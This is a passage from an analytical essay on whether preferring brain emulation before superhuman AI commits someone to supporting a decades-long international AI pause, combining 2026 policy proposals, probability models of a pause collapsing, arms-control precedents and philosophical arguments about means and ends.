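For emulation to come first, governments would have to agree on a pause and then keep it until an emulation was ready. A bad enough accident might produce an agreement within weeks, but on the dates used earlier, governments would have to keep it for 13 to 63 years. Those dates assume that AI would otherwise surpass humans in 2035, and some people expect that to happen much sooner. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. A pause that began then would have to last 20 to 70 years.

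### What people proposed in 2026

Slowing AI became a mainstream political subject in 2026. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They want the option of slowing development to gain time, and they point out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They do not ask for a pause now or say how long a slowdown should last.

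In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

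Even this modest plan has critics on both sides. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves an industry instead of restraining it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

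The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. A separate bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to limit their harmful effects, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

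The White House prefers voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed an accord with Trump at the end of September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

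British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, none of which is a pause: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and use of AI for good. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham calls the guardrails the start of a conversation and says that people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

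Voters might accept stricter limits on AI than their governments are offering. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not be willing to wait until 2060 for the medicine it might produce.

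The table compares these proposals with what emulation needs.

| Proposal | What it would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | One company's next large training run | About six weeks |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of each new model in AI research | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
| White House accord | Nothing | No delay |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing | No delay |
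| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development in the United States | Until a regulator has written rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence in the United States | Permanently |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More capable AI everywhere | Potentially decades |
| A pause for emulation | AI that would surpass humans, everywhere | 13 to 63 years |

Only the permanent ban and the draft treaty could last for decades. The ban would bind only the United States unless other countries passed similar bans, and its wording seems to cover a working emulation. Scher and colleagues offer the draft treaty as a long-term goal.

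Some safety researchers want a complete halt. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Those improvements could take two years or thirty. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to wait for emulation in particular, so people who want emulation first would have to join a campaign for a safety pause and hope it lasted until emulation was ready.

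### Why one company's delay buys so little

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

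The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and let the rest of its research continue. During the six weeks, its researchers can keep improving algorithms and data with help from the models they already have. When the run starts, it uses better methods than it would have in November and produces a better model, which makes up most of the lost time. Anthropic's competitors have not promised to wait, so even a longer delay would mostly change which company was ahead.

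A compulsory waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and find that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

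The 14-day wait left the mathematician Olle Häggström nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI starts to improve itself, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days.

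A 25-year pause for emulation is about 70 times as long as the 126-day delay. It would also have to stop most research, whereas a waiting period only slows research a little. Still, the power to extend a waiting period might be useful later, because an agency that can extend a 90-day wait could extend it to several years if the public demanded it, without a new law from Congress.

### Getting China to join

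An American pause would not last long unless China joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think developers in a third country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models, and may steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy. That could stretch six months into something longer, but it is hard to see how it could stretch them into decades. Chinese developers would still have their own researchers and chips, and once they had caught up, having no one to copy would slow them down but not stop them.

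There is little sign that the US or Chinese government wants a joint pause. When the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September, Washington and Beijing passed on it, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes this. But a hotline requires far less trust than letting the other country's inspectors into data centres for 25 years.

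Supporters of slowing AI disagree about how to approach China. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if the Chinese government still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei would negotiate while continuing to deny China advanced chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that he supports three bills in Congress to tighten those controls. Chip controls can slow China without its consent, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but the controls probably also make Chinese leaders more suspicious of an American proposal that both countries stop.

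Governments might change their minds after a disaster. Jurkovic thinks lobbying Congress or the Trump administration is promising only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the recent one involving the AI company Hugging Face. A treaty prompted by such a disaster would have strong support at first. But a 25-year pause agreed in 2027 would still be in force in 2051, and many of the officials then responsible for it would have been children when the disaster happened.

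### The chance that a pause survives

Let *h* be a pause's hazard rate, measured here per year. To find the chance that the pause lasts *T* years, divide the *T* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of collapse in each interval is about *hT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − hT/n)^n

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

exp(−hT)

The table gives the result for a three-year halt and for pauses of the lengths that emulation might need.

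| Yearly risk of collapse | 3 years | 13 years | 25 years | 63 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 77% | 61% | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | 8% | 0.2% |

For a 25-year pause to have an even chance of lasting, the risk of it ending must stay below about 2.8 per cent a year. That is hard to achieve because independent risks add up. Suppose each year there is a 1.5 per cent chance that the United States withdraws, the same chance that China does, and the same chance that someone else secretly builds the forbidden AI. The total risk is then 4.5 per cent a year, and the pause has about a one in three chance of lasting 25 years. Elections alone might end it. A pause that started in 2027 would have to survive six American presidential elections by 2052. If each had a 10 per cent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the pause would have only a 53 per cent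 chance of surviving all six.

The yearly risk of the pause ending could fall as inspectors gained experience and companies moved into other businesses. It could also rise, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous AI on fewer chips. If it rose steadily from 2 to 10 per cent over the 25 years, the pause would have a 22 per cent chance of lasting.

Nobody knows a pause's annual failure rate in advance, and this uncertainty makes a long pause slightly more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose that rates of 2 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely. The chance of the pause lasting 25 years is then the average of 61 and 8 per cent, or about 34 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if the rate were known to be 6 per cent. If the pause were still in force after ten years, the probability of the lower rate would rise from 50 to 69 per cent.

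Emulation's arrival date is also uncertain, and a pause that collapses too early can still help. In the simple race model used earlier, with AI about 10 years away, emulation comes first 8 per cent of the time without a pause. The next table assumes that a pause starts now and lasts until it collapses or an emulation arrives. In the middle column, AI development resumes where it left off after a collapse. In the last column, enough progress builds up during the pause for AI to surpass humans as soon as the pause ends.

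| Yearly risk of collapse | Emulation first if AI picks up where it left off | Emulation first if AI surpasses humans at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | 43% |
| 5% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% |

The figures in the last column are too pessimistic for pauses that collapse in their first few years, when little progress would have built up. The true figures probably lie between the columns. So a fairly fragile pause might double or triple emulation's chance of coming first and still leave that chance below half.

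### Binder's result about arriving sooner

The same formula lies behind Binder's estimate of how much it helps to finish an emulation sooner. If a crash programme delivers one after *T* years instead of *T* + *D*, the gain is the chance that the pause collapses between the two dates:

exp(−hT) × (1 − exp(−hD))

The factor in brackets is never larger than *hD*, so the gain is at most *hD* exp(−*hT*). Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero shows that this expression is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, that is, when the average life of the pause equals the time the emulation takes. Substituting that value gives a maximum of

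D/(eT)

where *e* is about 2.718. If the pause is very stable, an emulation will arrive in time anyway. If it is very unstable, it will have collapsed long before either date. Speed matters most between these extremes.

With *T* = 12 months and *D* = 0.3 months, this gives Binder's maximum of 0.9 per cent. For a project that takes 25 years, finishing one year sooner adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the chance that the pause lasts long enough, and finishing five years sooner adds at most 7.4. But cutting a 40-year wait to 20 years would raise that chance from 25 to 50 per cent if the yearly risk of collapse were 3.5 per cent. People who expect a pause to be fragile therefore have a strong reason to fund emulation research while the pause lasts.

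All this assumes that there is a pause. Binder guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, but that guess is for a halt after AGI, when the danger might be obvious and emulation might take only a year or so. A pause that started before AGI and lasted for decades would require more of governments, and they would have less evidence of danger. If we still use 10 per cent as the chance of agreement, and 5 per cent as the yearly risk of collapse, the chance that governments both agree on a 25-year pause and keep it is about 3 per cent. With more optimistic figures of 30 per cent and 2 per cent, it is about 18 per cent. Binder's 10 per cent already includes some allowance for keeping the moratorium going, so 3 per cent may be a little too low, but neither estimate rests on much evidence.

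### What earlier restraint achieved

Past attempts to hold back dangerous technologies give some idea of the yearly risk that a pause would fail. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear weapons as their main example. There has been no large-scale nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the first atomic bomb, although many experts expected one. They write that another eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough. On the dates used in this report, that would certainly be enough time to develop emulation.

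But avoiding nuclear war is not the same as stopping countries from building nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested them by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Israel had probably built some in secret. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them since, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The weapons have spread much more slowly than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Still, four new nuclear powers in 56 years implies about a 7 per cent chance of a new one each year, and at that rate the chance of going 25 years without one is only 17 per cent. If even one new builder developed superhuman AI during a pause, that could be enough to prevent emulation from coming first.

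Three of the four built their weapons without ever joining the treaty, whereas an AI agreement would try to cover everyone, so the comparison understates a pause's chances in that respect. But a pause would demand more of the leading countries. The treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked everyone else not to build any, while an AI pause would require the two leading countries to stop their own programmes. That makes it more like nuclear disarmament, which has a worse record. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after about 30 years each, and from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three.

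The ban on biological weapons shows how a country can cheat on an agreement for years. The convention took effect in 1975 without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for the convention and one of the two whose cooperation mattered most, then committed the largest known violation, which lasted well over a decade. It secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make such weapons, partly in institutes that appeared to do civilian work. Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

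The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors and has worked better. It took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, hid part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons. The treaty survived because Syria's violations did not force the United States or Russia to rearm. It also helped that most armies had come to see chemical weapons as not very useful against an enemy with protective equipment.

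Scientists' restraint over editing the genes of human embryos is a weaker precedent. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to produce children this way until questions of safety and public consent were resolved. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he and a small team had done it, and that twin girls had been born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint did not collapse afterwards, because an edited baby gives its makers no power over anyone who abstains.

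In each of these cases, somebody eventually broke the rules or got around them. The restraint was still worthwhile because each violation did limited harm. A pause on AI could not survive many violations, because one group that built superhuman AI might end the race.

### Profit and ease of detection

Unlike any biological weapons programme, AI companies have many paying customers, and Karpf notes that Anthropic expects to tell investors it could sell into a market worth $30 trillion. Under a pause, companies, investors and workers would lose money every year and could campaign to end it. Patients waiting for cures would have an even better reason to join them.

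The pressure to end a pause might weaken with time, however. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) opposes a pause because it might be hard to end. It argues that AI advances mainly because investors keep increasing their spending. If a pause made them lose confidence, the money would not easily return, so the pause would probably turn into an AI winter, with only slow improvements in chips driving progress. If that is right, a pause would be most at risk in its first few years, because a smaller industry would later have less power to overturn it. The same collapse in investment would make chips scarcer for emulation.

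AI is easier to monitor than biology because a large training run is hard to hide, while a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But this advantage will shrink over a long pause as algorithms improve.

A cheater would also have more to gain than under a nuclear arms treaty, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might hope to disarm everyone else, which it could not do with a few extra bombs. Each government would therefore have to worry about even small violations, and might break the agreement merely because it suspected that a rival already had.

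### Whether fear could hold a pause together

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, so a government that understood this would have nothing to gain by cheating. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival was at stake, they could warn any holdout that they would use force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as an example of such enforcement.

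If world leaders came to share this belief, the yearly risk of a pause collapsing might be very low, and we could realistically hope for it to last several decades. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some country might be reckless enough to go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Many experts' estimates are closer to those odds than to certain death. Scher and colleagues cite a prediction by Amodei of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that things go catastrophically wrong, and a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Such odds justify a great deal of caution, but a government that was losing a war, or was convinced that its rival was cheating, might still take the risk.

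Force would not work against every country either. The United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, without much fear for its own cities. No country could do the same to the United States or China, so the pause would depend on both continuing to want it.

The sceptics' case is therefore strong even if the danger is real. The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises, the most prominent advocate of slowing down opposes a pause, and the measures companies have adopted gain only days or weeks. A treaty would have to overcome all this and then outlast several governments in Washington and at least one change of leadership in Beijing. Optimists can reply that the politics have already moved quickly. The heads of the leading companies had not called for a slowdown in July, but several had by September. If AI causes a serious disaster, opinion could move much further in a few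 months. Such shifts make an agreement easier to imagine, but they give little indication of whether governments would still support it in 2050.

Fear of AI is an especially unreliable basis for a pause for people who want human-derived successors, because it will fade if safety research succeeds during the pause. They would then have to persuade everyone else to forgo safe AI for another decade or more so that the first minds to surpass humans would be ones that began as human. At that stage, the yearly risk of the pause collapsing would probably be far above 10 per cent.

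A failed attempt could also leave emulation's supporters worse off than not trying. If the United States paused and China did not, the more cautious American developers might lose their lead and their influence over how AI turned out. If a treaty collapsed after ten years because one country had cheated, that country might be well ahead before anyone else restarted. Other failures would do less damage. If both countries withdrew openly after ten years and resumed at about the same level, emulation researchers would have gained a decade to work out how neurons learn.

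## When a preference commits a person to a policy

Someone might want emulation first, believe that only a long pause could bring it about, and expect any long pause to collapse. Under the argument's last premise, this person must still support a pause, because anyone who prefers an end must support the means necessary to it. Philosophers defend a similar principle, but it applies to ends that people intend, and few of those who prefer emulation first intend to make it happen.

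### Preferring, intending and judging best

A preference ranks outcomes. Someone who would rather live by the sea than in a city may still rationally stay in the city for years because their work and friends are there. The argument's first premise requires only a preference of this kind.

An intention is a commitment to act. Someone who intends to move to the coast looks at houses there and turns down a long contract in the city. People can prefer things they cannot bring about, such as a sunny weekend, but it makes no sense to intend them.

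To judge that a pause is the best policy overall, a person has to compare all its probable effects with what would happen without it. The comparison has to include the people who would die waiting for cures and the chance that the pause collapses. Someone who strongly wants emulation might therefore judge a pause to be a mistake, and someone with no interest in emulation might judge the same pause best because it makes AI safer.

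### The means-end principle

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives an exact version of the principle. Slightly simplified, it requires each person to make this sentence true of themselves at any given time:

If you intend an end *e*, believe that *e* will happen only if a means *m* does, and believe that *m* will happen only if you intend it, then you intend *m*.

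Suppose a president intends brain emulation to come first, believes this is impossible without a pause in developing newly designed AI, and knows there will be no pause unless she intends to bring one about. She would be irrational if she didn't intend to bring one about. Someone who merely prefers that emulation come first doesn't have the president's initial intention, so the principle requires nothing of them.

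Most citizens don't meet the last condition either. In Broome's example, the Queen has to be awake at six to catch a plane, but she need not intend to be if she will already be up at five to feed the corgis. A citizen can likewise expect governments to pause, or not to pause, whatever that citizen intends. The citizen may still have good reasons to support a pause, but declining to support one isn't inconsistent.

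The principle also allows a person to wait. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Kolodny and Brunero give the example of a new student who intends to earn a doctorate but doesn't have to intend now to submit the final paperwork, because they can trust themselves to do it when the time comes. Similarly, someone who intends emulation to come first could wait to back a pause until other countries were ready to join, as long as waiting did not make the pause impossible.

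A small chance of success may be enough for something to be a goal. Suppose you believe you will arrive on time only if you steal your neighbour's car, but think there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Kolodny and Brunero suggest that arriving on time can be your goal even if you don't strictly intend it. Emulation has perhaps a 1 to 8 per cent chance of coming first without a pause, so a neuroscientist could make that a goal and work towards it without supporting a pause.

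### Giving up the end

Even someone who intends emulation to come first can satisfy the principle without supporting a pause, by giving up that intention. Kolodny and Brunero give the example of a person who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If intending an end made the means obligatory, this person would be obliged to commit murder. The more sensible reading is that they must not intend to stay in power while refusing to do what they think it takes, and they can comply by giving up power.

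They could also stop believing that the murder is necessary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists as another way to comply. One objection to this reading of the principle is that it treats all the ways of complying alike, and it has some force here. If someone finds good evidence that AGI could build emulations during a short halt, they have a reason to stop thinking that a long pause is necessary. But if they instead talk themselves into the same belief because they dislike regulation, they have reasoned badly, even though they satisfy the principle equally well.

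Broome adds that adopting an end does not by itself give a person a reason to pursue it, since the end may be pointless or harmful. The means may also be unacceptable. Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that people ought not to do something wicked or crazy merely because it serves one of their ends.

If the only means to an end are unacceptable, that can also count against pursuing the end. In another of Kolodny and Brunero's examples, a college can improve its policies only by unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change, so reform would require killing him. One natural response is that this is a very strong reason not to reform the college. Similarly, a person who concludes that a pause would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths can decide that the world should not try to get emulation first, while still thinking that emulation first would have been better if it could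 have been achieved without those deaths.

A defender of the argument might therefore replace the premise about preferences with one about duty. If governments ought to make emulation come first, and this requires a pause, then they ought to pause. This version is more plausible, but it has a well-known problem when the people who take the first step are unlikely to take the later ones.

### Professor Procrastinate

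In a case retold in Timmerman and Cohen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. Procrastinate could write the review but wouldn't, even after agreeing. The philosopher Holly Smith published the original version of the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in an influential 1986 paper.

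The best outcome requires Procrastinate to agree, but agreeing would lead to the worst one. Actualists judge an act by what would actually follow from it, so they think Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think Procrastinate should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to the professor.

Kolodny and Brunero compare Professor Procrastinate with Professor Dispatch, who gets the same kind of request and would very probably do the work. Both may have equally good reasons to write a review, but Dispatch has more reason to agree to write one. Similarly, two people who want emulation first equally strongly can differ over a pause because only one of them expects governments to keep to it.

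Possibilists complain that actualism lets people off too easily, since it allows Procrastinate to escape a duty by being unreliable. That complaint is fair against a government that refuses to join a pause because it would probably cheat, but it doesn't apply to a citizen who expects others to cheat. According to Timmerman and Cohen, the possibilist Michael Zimmerman holds that what matters is what a person can control, and no voter in 2026 controls what the American and Chinese governments will do in 2045. On either view, a citizen can take the likely behaviour of future governments as given.

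A campaigner is much like a friend whom Procrastinate asks for advice. The friend, knowing the professor's habits, should surely advise declining. Some possibilists accept this even though they think the advice is false. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, the adults should not tell him to turn right. Campaigners who don't want to mislead anyone can say that governments ought to pause and keep the pause, but ought not to start if they are not going to keep it.

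Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism implies that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to agree and then write the review, although he can't do both. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that a person should be able to do everything they ought to do. Jackson and Pargetter replied that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he agreed, so if he did agree and write it, he would have had no duty to decline.

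*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, a 2009 blog post, points out that this reply fails if Procrastinate is merely very likely to let the student down. Even if he does write the review, agreeing was a bad bet when he made it. The post proposes instead that people can choose single acts but not sequences of acts. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline, although it would be good if he wrongly agreed and then wrote the review.

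A 25-year pause is also a sequence of choices, because a government can start one but its successors will decide each year whether to continue. Someone could therefore think that starting a fragile pause is a mistake and still be delighted if governments started one and it lasted. The comparison with Procrastinate isn't perfect, because governments can make it harder for their successors to back out. If they dismantled chip factories, for example, a later government would need years to rebuild them. Supporters of a pause who worry about Procrastinate's problem should put much of their effort into such measures.

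### The theory of the second best

Economists faced a related problem in improving imperfect economies. An ideally efficient economy must satisfy several conditions. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, satisfying the rest may no longer be the best policy. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, when an economy violates two or more conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might. Suppose a monopoly owns a factory that pollutes a river. The monopoly keeps output low to keep prices high, so breaking it up would correct the low output but increase the pollution.

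*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem applies well beyond economics, including to the principles by which people judge what is right. It seems to apply to emulation too. Ideally, all the leading powers would stop developing designed AI, the law would exempt emulation, and the pause would last until an emulation was ready. But if the pause is going to collapse after ten years, exempting emulation might do harm, because during the pause researchers could work out how neurons learn, and AI companies would be free to use the discovery when it ended.

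Aiming for the longest achievable pause might also be a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a quantity that we would ideally set high but can only set below 6. The best achievable value might be 2, and going closer to 6 would make things worse. Suppose likewise that emulation needs 25 years and no pause can last longer than ten. A ten-year pause would delay cures by a decade and let hardware improve, and it still wouldn't produce an emulation. A two-year pause might give safety researchers most of what they need with a fifth of the delay.

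Schwarz thinks that the best achievable state may still be the one closest to the ideal if we describe both by features that are valuable in themselves, and if more of each feature is always better. Long lives, safety and (for some people) human-derived successors are valuable in themselves, but years of pause are not. People who want emulation first should therefore compare policies by how much of these valuable features each would secure, not by how closely each resembles the ideal pause.

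The theorem shows only that a pause could be good if it lasted and bad if it didn't. To judge whether a fragile pause would be harmful, people need to estimate how likely each result is and how much it matters.

### A worked example

Suppose someone scores the possible futures as follows. A future with no pause is worth 60, and one in which emulation comes first is worth 100. Designed AI after a failed pause is worth only 55, perhaps because a less cautious country has taken the lead. Pausing costs 10 whether or not the pause lasts. If *p* is the chance that it lasts until emulation is ready, a pause is better than no pause when

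100*p* + 55(1 − *p*) − 10 > 60, or *p* > 1/3

A 25-year pause has a one in three chance of lasting if its yearly risk of collapse is a little over 4 per cent. For the same chance of lasting, the yearly risk could be as high as 8 per cent if emulation needed 13 years, but would have to stay below about 1.7 per cent if it needed 63. If the pause has a 10 per cent chance of lasting, it is worth 49.5, compared with 60 for no pause, so this person should oppose it even though emulation-first is by far their favourite outcome.

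The table shows how the answer depends on the scores.

| Change to the example | Chance of lasting needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Emulation-first is worth 75 | 75% |
| A failed pause is worth 40 | 50% |
| Pausing costs 20 | 56% |
| Pausing costs 3 if the pause fails, 10 if it lasts | 21% |
| No pause and a failed pause are each worth 20 | 13% |
| A failed pause is worth 75 | None |

The fifth row is probably more realistic than the basic example, because a pause that collapses early delays fewer cures. The sixth row describes a pessimist who expects designed AI to go badly with or without a failed pause. A pessimist loses less if a pause fails, and so can accept a much lower chance that the pause succeeds.

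Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, use the same kind of calculation to settle the dispute over Professor Procrastinate. In their example, a doctor, Stella, can give a patient two injections. Both together will cure him, but the first alone is harmful, and Stella might not give the second. If the cure would bring only a small benefit and the first injection alone would kill him, she shouldn't begin. If he will die tomorrow without the cure, she should take the risk. They base this on a theory of free will, but the arithmetic is just as useful to someone who rejects that theory.

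In the last row of the table, a failed pause leaves the world better off than no pause, because safety researchers have used the time well. At a 10 per cent chance of lasting, the pause is then worth

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 75 − 10 = 67.5

This beats no pause by 7.5. But someone who didn't care about emulation, and also valued a lasting pause at 75, would still gain 5 from pausing. So two thirds of the case for the pause comes from safety and one third from emulation. Emulation contributes more than safety only if the chance of the pause lasting is above 20 per cent. A person with these scores should support the pause, but it would be misleading for them to say they support it because they want emulation first.

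The example treats one person as deciding for everyone. A real supporter might raise the chance of a pause by one in a million, which makes the expected gain or loss a million times smaller but doesn't change whether it is a gain or a loss. A gain that small may not justify years of campaigning, so a person can think a pause is best and still spend their time on something else. They should still say they favour a pause if a pollster asks.

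Support can also affect how long a pause lasts. In the basic example, each extra percentage point in the chance that the pause lasts is worth 0.45. Someone who voted against a fragile pause could therefore have good reason to defend it once it had begun.

### What people can consistently hold

People who want emulation first can support a pause now if they think it has a good enough chance of lasting, or if they expect even a failed pause to make AI safer. They may campaign together now but later disagree about when the pause should end, because they want emulation first for different reasons. Supporters who are mainly concerned about safety should be willing to end the pause when designed AI is safe, even if no emulation is ready, and they may not care much whether the law exempts emulation research. Those who want human-derived successors need that exemption and a pause that continues until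 emulation arrives.

Others can make their support for a pause conditional on other countries joining. Suppose an American pause has a 10 per cent chance of lasting and a joint pause with China has a 40 per cent chance. In the basic example, the American pause is worth 49.5 and the joint one is worth 63, so it makes sense to want the second and reject the first. If China would otherwise stay out, going first is worthwhile only if it makes China at least 78 per cent likely to join. That threshold would be lower if the United States could resume quickly and with little loss after a refusal. This position is sincere only if the person would back the joint pause if China offered it, so a politician who sets the condition because it will never be met is opposed to a pause.

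People who don't value emulation coming first for its own sake can back a short pause after AGI. This policy depends on a later step that other people may not take, so its supporters face Procrastinate's problem too. If they thought governments would race ahead as soon as AGI arrived, they could not consistently oppose an earlier pause on the grounds that a later one would be enough.

Someone can also fund emulation research without trying to slow designed AI. Donors who expect designed AI within ten years can't consistently say that they intend emulation to come first and that funding alone will be enough. But they can say that they are raising a small chance of emulation coming first, or preparing for a pause in designed AI that others may bring about.

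Finally, a person can keep the preference as a wish. They can think the world would have been better if emulation had come first, but judge that no available policy would do more good than harm, and so do nothing or even vote against a pause. This is consistent, and may be what many people who express the preference believe. But someone who sincerely held this wish would have to reconsider that judgment if emulation turned out to be five years away, or if the United States and China agreed on a pause that looked likely to last. If they would refuse even a pause that had no downsides and was certain to last, it is hard to see in what sense they prefer emulation first.
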